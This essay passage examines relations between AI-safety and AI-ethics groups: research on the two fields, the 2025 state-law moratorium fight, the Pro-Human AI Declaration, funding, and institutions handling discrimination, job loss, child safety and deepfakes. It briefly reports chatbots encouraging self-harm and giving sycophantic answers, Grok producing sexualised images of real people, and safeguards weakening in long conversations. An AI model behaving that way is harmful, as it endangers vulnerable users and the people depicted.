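Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, call the clean division of labour "compartmentalized coexistence", one of four ways they think AI safety and AI ethics can deal with each other. They collected 3,555 research papers, about half from each field, and sorted all but 19, whose full text they could not get.

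| Mode | What people do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | 32 |
| Disengagement | Leave the other field's arguments alone | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Acknowledge the other field and pursue a separate agenda | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Set out the disagreements and work on problems that belong to both fields | 59 |

An AI model sorted the papers by giving each one two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly the paper dealt with the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. A confrontational paper scores high on the first scale and low on the second, and a coexisting paper does the reverse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand. Their agreement with the model was only moderate until they read its reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the higher agreement they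 finally report is not a fully independent check on the model.

The 95.4 per cent figure is also less alarming than it looks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the other field, but they also count papers that simply have no reason to discuss it. Someone who proves a theorem about fair lending has no particular reason to bring up loss of human control. Supporters of separate organisations would expect most research to look like this.

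Outright hostility was rare, but it was more common in the ethics papers. About 1.5 per cent of them were confrontational, compared with 0.3 per cent of the safety papers. Häggström had formed the same impression from public debate.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when one group handles fairness and another handles alignment, both can miss problems that involve the two. They cite research in which methods for making language models less toxic also biased the models against marginalised groups. Neither a safety team that measured only toxicity nor a fairness team that studied only hiring software would have noticed that bias.

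Another neglected problem is many AI systems failing together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on it across the two fields. If forty employers buy different hiring programs built on the same underlying model, one flaw could shut a woman out of all forty jobs. Shared components could also let one attack disable many systems at once, which would interest people who study catastrophes. Neither the researchers nor the civil-rights group would see the whole problem in their ordinary work.

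This objection is serious if the groups divide the work and then ignore each other, but weaker if they campaign together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves say that coexistence can help divided groups build broad coalitions and present a united front to regulators. The groups could keep their research separate and still draft a bill together, which would require them to face questions like those about incident reports.

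Separate organisations might have trouble finding the right people for a joint campaign. Among the papers that bridge the two fields, 13 of the 38 from AI safety discussed public oversight, which includes audits and incident reporting, but only 1 of the 21 from AI ethics did. Of the 26 confrontational ethics papers, 7 discussed it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a safety group looking for an ethicist to help with a reporting law may find one among the ethicists who criticise AI safety.

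### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the camps as fragile. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 per cent of these links to 5 per cent of papers, though their detailed results are about authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes through the network from a safety author to an ethics author. When the researchers randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. The result is therefore poor evidence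 of a special weakness between the two camps, because a few very well-connected authors would hold this network together whatever they worked on.

Their figures on individual authors are more encouraging. Of the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection, 2,328 had written on both subjects, judging by the keywords in their work. This is a crude test, since an author can mention fairness without knowing much about it. But if even a tenth of those 2,328 understand both fields, more than 200 people could help the camps draft a bill.

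Co-authorship can show who does research together, but much less about how organisations behave. A union's lawyer and a PauseAI campaigner could spend a year on the same bill without writing a conference paper, while two co-authors may work for institutions that have no other contact. Roytburg and Miller also left out journals and preprints, and many campaign groups publish nothing at academic conferences. People who favour separate organisations want most research to stay separate, so a low rate of joint papers is little evidence against their position. Actual campaigns are more useful for judging it.

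### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Child-protection charities, unions, musicians, civil-rights groups and AI-safety groups all opposed the moratorium, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

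The campaign suited an incompletely theorised agreement very well. A children's charity wanted to keep state laws on chatbots, musicians wanted to keep laws against imitating their voices, and safety groups wanted states to remain free to regulate the most powerful models. A single vote gave them all what they wanted, and they did not have to draft anything together. Supporters of an incident-reporting law, by contrast, would have to agree on every clause.

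Even so, a proposed compromise might have divided the alliance. Shortly before the vote, the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for certain laws, including those on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn soon withdrew her support. If the compromise had survived, some of the allies might have accepted it, even though it would still have frozen state laws on catastrophic risk.

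The alliance's contribution to the result is hard to judge, because governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers and might have won without AI-safety groups. The victory was also incomplete, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But the Senate's vote left states free to keep legislating, as Illinois later did.

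### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The next large alliance tried to agree on what it wanted as well as what it opposed. On 4 March 2026 a group of unions, churches, parents' organisations, campaigners and AI researchers published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the participants wrote the declaration at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans.

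The organisations that signed include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Public Citizen, along with AI-safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. Individual signatories include Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Yoshua Bengio and MIRI's Malo Bourgon.

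Meredith Whittaker's signature is the most interesting, because she had called extreme AI risk a "ghost story". The declaration would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Whittaker could have signed this without changing her mind, because someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy gives up very little by agreeing to ban it and may care much more about the other 32 principles.

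Many of those principles concern harms that people suffer now. The signatories want companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and to stop exploiting children's emotional attachment to machines. Developers would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties for prohibited systems aimed at children or for products that caused catastrophic harm. The signatories also want it to be possible to find out why an AI system hurt somebody and who was responsible. That last principle could support an incident-reporting law, though it doesn't settle any of the questions about how to draft one.

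Stix and Maas warn against vagueness, and the declaration avoids it only in places. A politician could fairly easily turn the demand for labels or an off-switch into a bill, but it is much less clear what a law on solving "real problems" or sharing prosperity "broadly" would require. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

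None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination. The women whom the hiring software rejected could use the sections on liability and on explaining failures, but an alliance broad enough to include Bannon and the teachers' union did not name the wrong done to them. As of May 2026, three well-known research centres on present-day harms were also missing from the list of organisations: AI Now, Data & Society, and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. They may have objected to the text or not been asked. Either way, the declaration did more to join AI-safety groups with unions, churches and parents than with the critics who had attacked the pause letter.

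The alliance has since become more permanent. On 15 September 2026, Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations from technology, research, philanthropy and campaigning. It has its own chief executive, and its steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty and Mila, the Montreal research institute. Members plan to coordinate their policy work, develop campaign messages and cooperate with countries other than the United States and China. They also want to design their own AI systems, which goes well beyond campaigning for a law.

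So far the results are mostly organisation and publicity. The Future of Life Institute had already started an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. Five days after the declaration appeared, the institute announced that it would help Florida's state agencies create a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The form is a modest, practical step towards incident reporting, although there is no evidence that the declaration led to it. In November 2026 the online petition *Pro Human Declaration* was still collecting signatures towards a target of one million. The organisers planned to take the text to policymakers and company executives after reaching that target.

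### Allies with mistaken reasons

Andy Masley, a writer who is worried about extreme AI risk, advises safety advocates to be careful with opponents of new data centres, who look like natural allies for a group that wants to slow AI down. He argues that much of the opposition depends on false or misleading claims about water and electricity, which advocates should not repeat to win support. He cites, for example, a headline that seemed to blame a data centre's ordinary water use for dry taps, although the story was about the construction work.

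Part of Masley's objection is that local bans would do little for safety. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked centres elsewhere. The most advanced training happens at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. A politician who supports a ban can claim to have been tough on AI, and may see no need for a second bill that regulates the models. Masley calls these views speculative. He makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy.

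Masley's other complaint is about honesty, and it would apply even if the bans worked. Safety advocates ask the public to believe extraordinary claims about the future, so they need to be careful with facts that anyone can check. He also expects bad statistics to attract recruits who are unwilling to question them. MIRI gave similar reasons for refusing to use job loss as a hook. Masley offers no example of a safety group that lost credibility this way, and says he knows of none that spreads the false figures. Faster, Please!'s *A deep-dive on data centers* mentions that he receives support from Coefficient Giving, so he shares a funder with some of the groups he is advising.

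The Pro-Human campaign shows how the problem could arise without anybody planning it. The declaration does not mention data centres, water or electricity. But the campaign group Ekō collects signatures for it, and Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says that AI is "increasing our energy and healthcare bills". It gives no figures, though the claim about energy may well be true in some places. Some complaints about data centres are certainly true. The description of a podcast, *Andy Masley on the data center backlash* (2026), accepts that they cause noise and air pollution, and that large construction projects occasionally disrupt nearby water supplies.

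An incompletely theorised agreement lets each ally keep its own reasons, including bad ones. Stix and Maas had in mind people who disagree about values or about an uncertain future. A claim about how much water a building uses is different, because somebody can look up the answer. The eight researchers could therefore sign a shared text that they believe, refuse to repeat an ally's doubtful figures, and tell journalists who ask that they doubt them. The civil-rights group should have the same freedom. If the researchers told a legislature that AI might cause human extinction within ten years, the group's lawyers could say they doubted it and still support the bill.

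## Whether existing institutions have the money, powers and skill

Anyone who thinks the eight researchers should decline the hiring offer is relying on someone else to help the rejected applicants. People who want AI-safety organisations to keep a narrow focus often describe existing institutions as well funded, which can mean that they have a large total budget, that they spend a lot on the problem in question, or that they are able to address it. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had a total budget of $455 million in fiscal 2024, but probably spent very little of it on discrimination by software. Even a large share would have achieved little if the commission could not demand an employer's records, or if nobody on its staff could work out from them why a program ranked women low.

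An institution can have plenty of money, powers or skill but hardly any of the other two, so whether existing institutions are equipped needs checking separately for discrimination, job loss, child safety and deepfake abuse. Most of the figures for public agencies below date from 2024 and 2025. American budgets and priorities have been changing quickly, so some agencies may now be smaller than these figures suggest.

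### What donors give to each side

The argument from neglectedness developed when AI safety had very little money. In 2015 Open Philanthropy listed five organisations in the field. MIRI had taken in $1,237,557 the year before, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, had a budget of about $1 million. The other three were too new to have figures. Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, and more than 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million.

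The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of donors, add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

The 2026 total is uncertain. It counts some money twice, because one funder gives to another, and Coefficient's billion covers all catastrophic risks, not only those from AI. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grant recipients. Some of that money may go to a present-day harm, since the foundation's priorities include AI's effects on young people. But even if half the total should not have been counted, more than $900 million would remain, and the directory leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

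The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent $7.66 million in 2025, about six times its 2014 income, according to its *Financial Statements*. Other groups have grown faster. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces that FAR.AI, a research group, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports in *Funders* that it received a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

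In 2025 ten foundations concerned mainly with AI's present effects, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, launched Humanity AI and promised it $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* divides the initiative's concerns into democracy, education, culture, work and security, with automated decisions about credit under security. The pledge averages $100 million a year across all five areas, less than a fifth of what Manifund's donors gave in 2025.

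Humanity AI made its first pooled grants in May 2026. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, it gave $8 million to 12 organisations and set aside another $10 million for an open call later in the year. AI Now and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) received $500,000 each. None of the grants was specifically for protecting children or helping victims of deepfake abuse. Humanity AI (2026) opened the call in September and invited projects on education, work and culture.

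DAIR is small. It spent $1.7 million in the year to June 2025, according to a tax return on Siviq, a charity data website. That was its first active year as a separate charity, and it took in $7.1 million, so it may spend much more in future. Its income included support from the large foundations. The Ford Foundation's *General Support* records a grant of $1.25 million to DAIR, and the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records one of $800,000.

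AI Now's budget is harder to establish because it has had its own tax exemption only since June 2025, and Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc* has no tax return for it. Its largest recent grant may be the $2 million listed in the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, but that money is for work on national security and would do little for someone rejected by hiring software.

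Loi and colleagues complain that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources", and they seem to be right about charities that specialise in AI. Coefficient's grant to Epoch AI was 13 times what DAIR spent in a year, and larger than Humanity AI's first round. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that AI-ethics groups also had no money in the 2026 elections.

Funding does not move easily between AI safety and work on present-day harms. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI-safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, which would exclude a charity for deepfake victims.

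Not every large AI-related grant pays for work on harm. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, mainly to explore how AI could help them with services, the arts and journalism. The recipients may do a great deal of good with the money, but they are unlikely to investigate harm by a lender, for example.

### Real figures in the formula

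These figures can replace some of the invented ones in the k/S formula, which estimates the good done by the next dollar. With $566 million a year going to extreme AI risk and $100 million to Humanity AI's concerns, the next dollar does equal good in either area only if k is 5.7 times as large for extreme AI risk. On the 2026 figures, k has to be 18.5 times as large. Many supporters of a narrow focus would put the ratio far higher, so the growth in funding need not change their minds, but it weakens the claim that the field is severely short of money. Even if we count all of Musk's gift as a single year's spending, annual funding grew about 46-fold between 2015 and 2025. Unless k has risen, the next dollar now does about a forty-sixth as much good as it did in 2015.

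The comparison leaves out public money, which makes up most of what society spends on these harms. Adding the EEOC's $455 million to the $100 million brings the required ratio down to almost exactly 1. But most of that budget has nothing to do with software, so k would have to cover all employment discrimination too. The formula should use what regulators, unions and charities together spend on the part of each problem that AI causes, but nobody seems to publish that figure.

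Extreme AI risk may also become much less neglected within the eight researchers' careers. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that new philanthropic fortunes could support spending of $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes. If one per cent of the lower figure went to AI safety, strictly defined, that would be $370 million a year, nearly four times Humanity AI's average. However, according to an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, AI's new prominence had not yet brought in many new large donors apart from the OpenAI Foundation.

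### Discrimination

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, American law can apply to biased hiring software even when nobody meant to discriminate. Suppose a program puts forward 30 per cent of the men who apply and 18 per cent of the women. The women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's, well below the 80 per cent that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough warning line. The employer then has to show that the program's method is related to the job and necessary to the business. If it does, the women can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory method.

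The EEOC's budget came to about $5,100 for each of the 88,531 new complaints it received in fiscal 2024. In 2023 it won $365,000 from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant exposed the rule by applying twice with different dates of birth. Nobody had to look inside a neural network, so the eight researchers would have added very little.

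Since January 2025 the EEOC has retreated from this work. It took down its guidance on AI in hiring. President Trump dismissed two of its commissioners, which left it without a quorum until October. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, the kind that hiring software is most likely to lead to, and the EEOC's leaders told staff to close the ones they had by the end of September. The workers in those cases could still sue, but they would have to find their own lawyers. The administration also asked Congress to cut the commission's budget for fiscal 2026 by about 4 per cent, to about $435 million, but that matters much less than the change in priorities.

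The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, had about 1,700 employees at the start of 2025. In April its new leaders tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of them, but lawsuits delayed the dismissals. In July Congress cut the maximum that the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half.

State officials and private lawyers have taken on some of the work. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over an underwriting model that the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint in March 2025 alleging that an automated video interview worked badly for a deaf Indigenous woman. In the largest case, Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that other applicants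 over 40 could join the age-discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned. A private case this large might change employers' behaviour more than many small settlements, but it could take years.

New York City has ample legal power to regulate automated hiring tools but has used it poorly. Since 2023 it has required employers who use these tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. The city agency responsible for enforcement checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach. In December 2025, auditors from the state comptroller's office reported that they had checked the same companies and found at least 17. They were also government auditors, so the city may have lacked persistence more than expertise in machine learning.

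British regulators have shown they can examine the tools themselves. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, audited suppliers of AI recruitment software and made nearly 300 recommendations. But the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, has had only about £17 million a year for all its work.

The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk, which obliges its makers to check their data and keep records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone those duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The EU also has a new AI Office, with more than 125 staff in 2025, but its main job is to supervise general-purpose models. Responsibility for hiring tools falls mostly to national authorities, and many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities.

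### Job loss

Governments already spend heavily on people who lose their jobs. American states paid out more than $30 billion in unemployment benefits in 2024, and the federal government gave the states about $1.1 billion more to help laid-off workers retrain or find new jobs. This is far more than AI-safety donors could contribute. Another advantage is that workers can get this help without having to prove that AI caused their job loss.

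The system still has large gaps. Fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive benefits at any one time. A federal programme for workers displaced by foreign trade stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, and Congress has created no equivalent for automation. If AI put a million more people out of work in a year, the retraining fund would come to $1,100 for each of them, even if nobody else used it.

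Retraining may not work very well either. The Department of Labor commissioned Mathematica, a research firm, to run a large randomised trial of the federal programmes. Personal help from an adviser raised people's earnings, but adding access to funded training had not raised them further after 30 months. So a larger budget would not necessarily solve the problem, and labour economists are much better placed than AI-safety researchers to find out what would.

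Unlike benefits, unions can help workers before their jobs disappear, by bargaining with employers. After a strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars studios from treating AI-generated text as a writer's work or forcing writers to use AI. The guild won this through ordinary bargaining, without a new law. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and in private companies it is about one in seventeen. The AFL-CIO, the main federation, represents nearly 15 million workers and has its own Tech Institute, but a freelance illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator usually has no union.

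No American regulator can forbid a company from replacing people with software. The usual legal duty is to give notice. Federal law requires employers with 100 or more workers to warn them 60 days before a mass layoff. In March 2025 New York State began asking employers to say in their notices whether automation was a cause. Employers may not be willing to admit that it was, so their answers are weak evidence of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

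The most serious shortage is probably knowledge of how AI is affecting work. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, which did not help confidence in the official figures. The MacArthur Foundation's grants in support of Humanity AI include $1 million to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, for research on measuring AI's effects on work. The British government set up a unit on AI and the future of work in January 2026. AI-safety groups could contribute forecasts of what systems will soon be able to do, but turning those forecasts into estimates of unemployment requires economists.

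European law goes further on how software may treat workers. An EU directive that member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026 prevents delivery and taxi platforms from dismissing people by algorithm alone. This helps couriers whom a program would otherwise dismiss without explanation, but not those whose employers replace them with robots.

### Child safety

Criminals use image generators to make sexual images of children, and police forces and charities have dealt with such images for decades. Chatbots sometimes encourage children to harm themselves or draw them into sexual conversations. That problem is only a few years old, and institutions are still working out who should deal with it.

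The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a largely government-funded American charity, runs the hotline to which technology companies must report abuse images. It received 20.5 million reports in 2024, of which about 67,000 (roughly 0.3 per cent) involved generative AI, up from 4,700 the year before. Most of the centre's money and staff time must therefore have gone to other work. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which finds such images and has them taken down, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. These charities have the police contacts, secure systems and trained analysts that the eight researchers lack.

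The law generally makes it a crime to create these images, even to test whether an image generator can produce them, so a responsible tester has to leave out the most important test. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let authorised developers and child-protection charities run it. An authorised charity would still need people who know how to get round a model's safeguards. AI-safety groups have such people, because they use the same skill to check whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

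American parents of teenagers who had killed themselves sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, before regulators had done much about chatbots. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases. Lawsuits compensate some families and frighten companies, but they come after a death, and a settlement can leave the public knowing little about how the product failed.

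The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test chatbots for effects on children. It can demand documents that no charity could obtain. But it had only about $426 million and 1,300 staff in fiscal 2024 to police fraud and monopolies across most of the economy, and its chairman planned to cut the staff to about 1,100.

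State attorneys general have been the most active officials on this issue. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies that they would use every power they had to protect children from predatory products. In December, 42 signed a letter calling chatbots' sycophantic and delusional answers a danger to the public. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. The attorneys general can use general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, so they need not wait for a law on chatbots, and both parties support the work. But a trial over why a chatbot said what it did would cost much more than a letter, because it would require expert witnesses and months of access to the model.

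OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. To check this, an outside investigator would have to simulate hundreds of long exchanges with imaginary teenagers. Researchers who study sycophancy already run similar experiments. Existing institutions have the powers and some of the money to address this harm, but too few people who can test a model as thoroughly as its maker does.

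British law also had a gap, which left the communications regulator, Ofcom, with money and staff but without power over some chatbots. Ofcom has built up a large online-safety department, and the National Audit Office expected the preparations alone to cost £169 million by March 2025. But Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act with social networks and search engines in mind, and the Act did not cover every chatbot that talks privately with one person. In February 2026 the government promised to close the gap.

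### Deepfake abuse

Legislators have acted faster on deepfakes than on the other three harms. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including fake ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. In Britain, creating a fake sexual image of someone without their consent became a crime in February 2026, even if nobody else ever sees the image.

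Regulators can already act against some AI harms, as they did in early 2026 after users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, found that it would undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. X restricted the feature that month under pressure from all three. The authorities noticed the problem and found laws that applied without help from AI-safety organisations, but they acted too late to protect the people in those images.

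Small operators are harder to deal with than X. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turn photographs of people into fake nudes, and several went offline. Ofcom fined the company behind one such site £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check its users' ages. Anyone can download an open image model and run it at home, where neither a platform nor a regulator will see what it produces. Researchers might be able to make such models harder to misuse before release, but they cannot recall the ones people already have.

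Victims of intimate-image abuse mostly need someone to get the pictures removed. Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline does this case by case. Its sister service, StopNCII, lets victims create a digital fingerprint of an image without sending the image to anyone, and participating platforms then block anything that matches. The technology works reasonably well on the platforms that have joined, but there are too few caseworkers and too few cooperative websites.

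The FTC has to enforce the 48-hour rule, but the Act gave it no extra money to do so. It may become good at fining large platforms that ignore requests, but it is much less likely to pursue a website with no known owner. A victim whose image has spread across thirty sites could also spend weeks sending requests.

### Where the premise holds

| Harm | Main institutions and scale | What they have done about AI | Main shortage |
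|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | EEOC: $455 million in fiscal 2024. Britain's equality commission: about £17 million a year | iTutorGroup and Earnest settlements, British audits of recruitment tools, private suit against Workday | Willingness to enforce at US federal level, and sometimes technical skill |
| Job loss | US states: over $30 billion in benefits in 2024. AFL-CIO: nearly 15 million workers | Writers' contract, New York's layoff question, British unit on the future of work | Reliable measurement, effective retraining and power to prevent layoffs |
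| Child safety | FTC: about $426 million and 1,300 staff in fiscal 2024. Ofcom: £169 million for online-safety preparations | FTC inquiry, letters from over 40 attorneys general, lawsuits | People who can test chatbots and image generators |
| Deepfake abuse | FTC and Ofcom, as above, with small victims' charities | Take It Down Act, British ban on creation, investigations of Grok | Caseworkers, and reach over small websites and downloaded models |

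The view that existing institutions have the money, powers and skill to deal with present-day harms is strongest for job loss. They are not handling it especially well, but they lack economic knowledge and political agreement, which AI-safety organisations are not particularly able to provide. For deepfake abuse, existing institutions mostly have the powers they need but not the money. A donor could do a lot of good by paying for caseworkers, but there would be little reason to hire people who study neural networks for that job.

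Child safety is the area where AI-safety researchers look most useful. Prosecutors and regulators have opened investigations that depend on how models behave, but few of them employ people who can determine this. Researchers could help without taking over the cause, by spending a few weeks as expert witnesses or by lending someone to a charity that has permission to test image generators.

Whether existing institutions can deal with discrimination, the problem the researchers chose, depends heavily on the country and the year. Before 2025, a defender of the narrow focus could reasonably have told them that the EEOC was dealing with it, or soon would be. In the United States, that is no longer a good reason to decline the work. The commission still has most of its budget, but eight people who can explain a ranking algorithm would not persuade it to bring a disparate-impact case. They would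 be more useful to Massachusetts or to the lawyers suing Workday.

The foundation's money might achieve more than the researchers' time. DAIR spent about $646,000 on pay and benefits in the year to June 2025, according to its return on Siviq, and eight experienced AI researchers would probably cost more than that. A civil-rights group could use the same grant to hire two or three software testers and keep them for several years. It would then have the in-house skill to test later programs, which people who want to leave the job to existing institutions assume it already has.

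## Whether the two causes compete for public attention or help each other

A foundation that gives its money to the eight researchers cannot give the same money to a civil-rights group. Public attention may not be fixed in the same way. If the researchers turn down the hiring offer and tell newspapers what they have learned about deceptive AI, readers might think less about the applicants whom the software rejected. But they might also start to wonder what other AI systems are getting wrong, and hiring software would be an obvious one to check.

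People who call extinction risk a distraction usually assume that the public and politicians will give AI only a fixed amount of attention, so attention to extreme risks leaves less for present-day harms. Economists call this crowding out. The rival view is that total attention can grow, because a frightening story about one danger puts AI on front pages and makes it easier for people with other complaints about AI to get a hearing.

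Both models can be partly right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a committee holds ten hearings on AI in a year, seven of them on present-day harms. After a widely reported warning about extinction, it holds sixteen the next year, eight of them on present-day harms. Critics of the warning could correctly say that the share of hearings on present-day harms fell from 70 to 50 per cent, while its defenders could point to the one additional hearing. The rejected applicants would probably care more about the number of hearings, unless all sixteen led to a single bill, in which case the share might matter more.

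### Worries that nobody sets against each other

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu advised people to recognise the harm AI was already doing to them and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". In his reply, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that nobody reasons this way about other dangers. He made much the same comparison with climate change as Yoshua Bengio does.

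Some readers thought Acemoglu could have made a better argument, that public interest in AI is limited and the larger problem should get more of it. Alexander (2021) replied the next day, in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, by listing similar arguments that sound strange. He noted that nobody tells people to worry about officers who fake evidence instead of police brutality, objects to preparing for pandemics because people are dying of pneumonia now, or tells opponents of nuclear war to think about the civil war in Ethiopia instead. The pneumonia and Ethiopia examples closely resemble the AI dispute because each compares a speculative disaster with a smaller one already happening.

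Alexander borrows two terms from economics to explain this. Two worries are complements if concern about one increases concern about the other, as probably happens with the two kinds of police misconduct, and substitutes if it reduces it. Unrelated worries barely affect each other, even though the same newspapers cover them. Alexander thinks it would be odd if near-term and long-term AI risk were the only substitutes in public life.

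AI is probably not the only field in which people say one concern distracts from another. People complain that airport staff inspect shoes when they should be checking passenger lists. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and some environmentalists complain that climate change absorbs all the attention. Alexander also suggests that advocates for different causes may have an unspoken agreement not to attack one another. If so, their silence tells us little about whether the causes compete.

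Alexander finds a trade-off in money more plausible than one in attention. Someone once argued that funders should spend less on seeking cures for disabling conditions and more on supporting people who have them, which makes sense if an agency has to divide a disability budget. But no general AI fund pays for both kinds of AI work. In 2021 much of the money for work on extreme AI risk came from donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which Alexander expected to turn to nuclear war or pandemics if it gave up on AI. Coefficient Giving filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophe, which suggests that such donors still behave in roughly this way.

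A trade-off is therefore most plausible when both causes must draw on a single body's fixed resources. Humanity AI has one grant budget, so a dollar spent on its national security work cannot also pay for work on biased lending. If a hearing has room for four witnesses, a second expert on deceptive AI takes the place of someone from a civil-rights group. A bill is less rigid, because legislators can add clauses, but its sponsors may have to give up one clause to save another. None of these limits applies to a person reading the news.

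Some members of the public do think of causes as competing for a fixed pool of attention, though not only with other AI issues. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 per cent of the public agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and 26 per cent disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36 per cent said other priorities mattered more, which would be about 9 per cent of everyone. They were particularly likely to mention climate change.

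### What headlines did to 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report the most direct test so far of the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments and registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not choose them to fit the results. The experiments had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

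One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but sound as similar as possible. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

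The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If people had a fixed amount of attention, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

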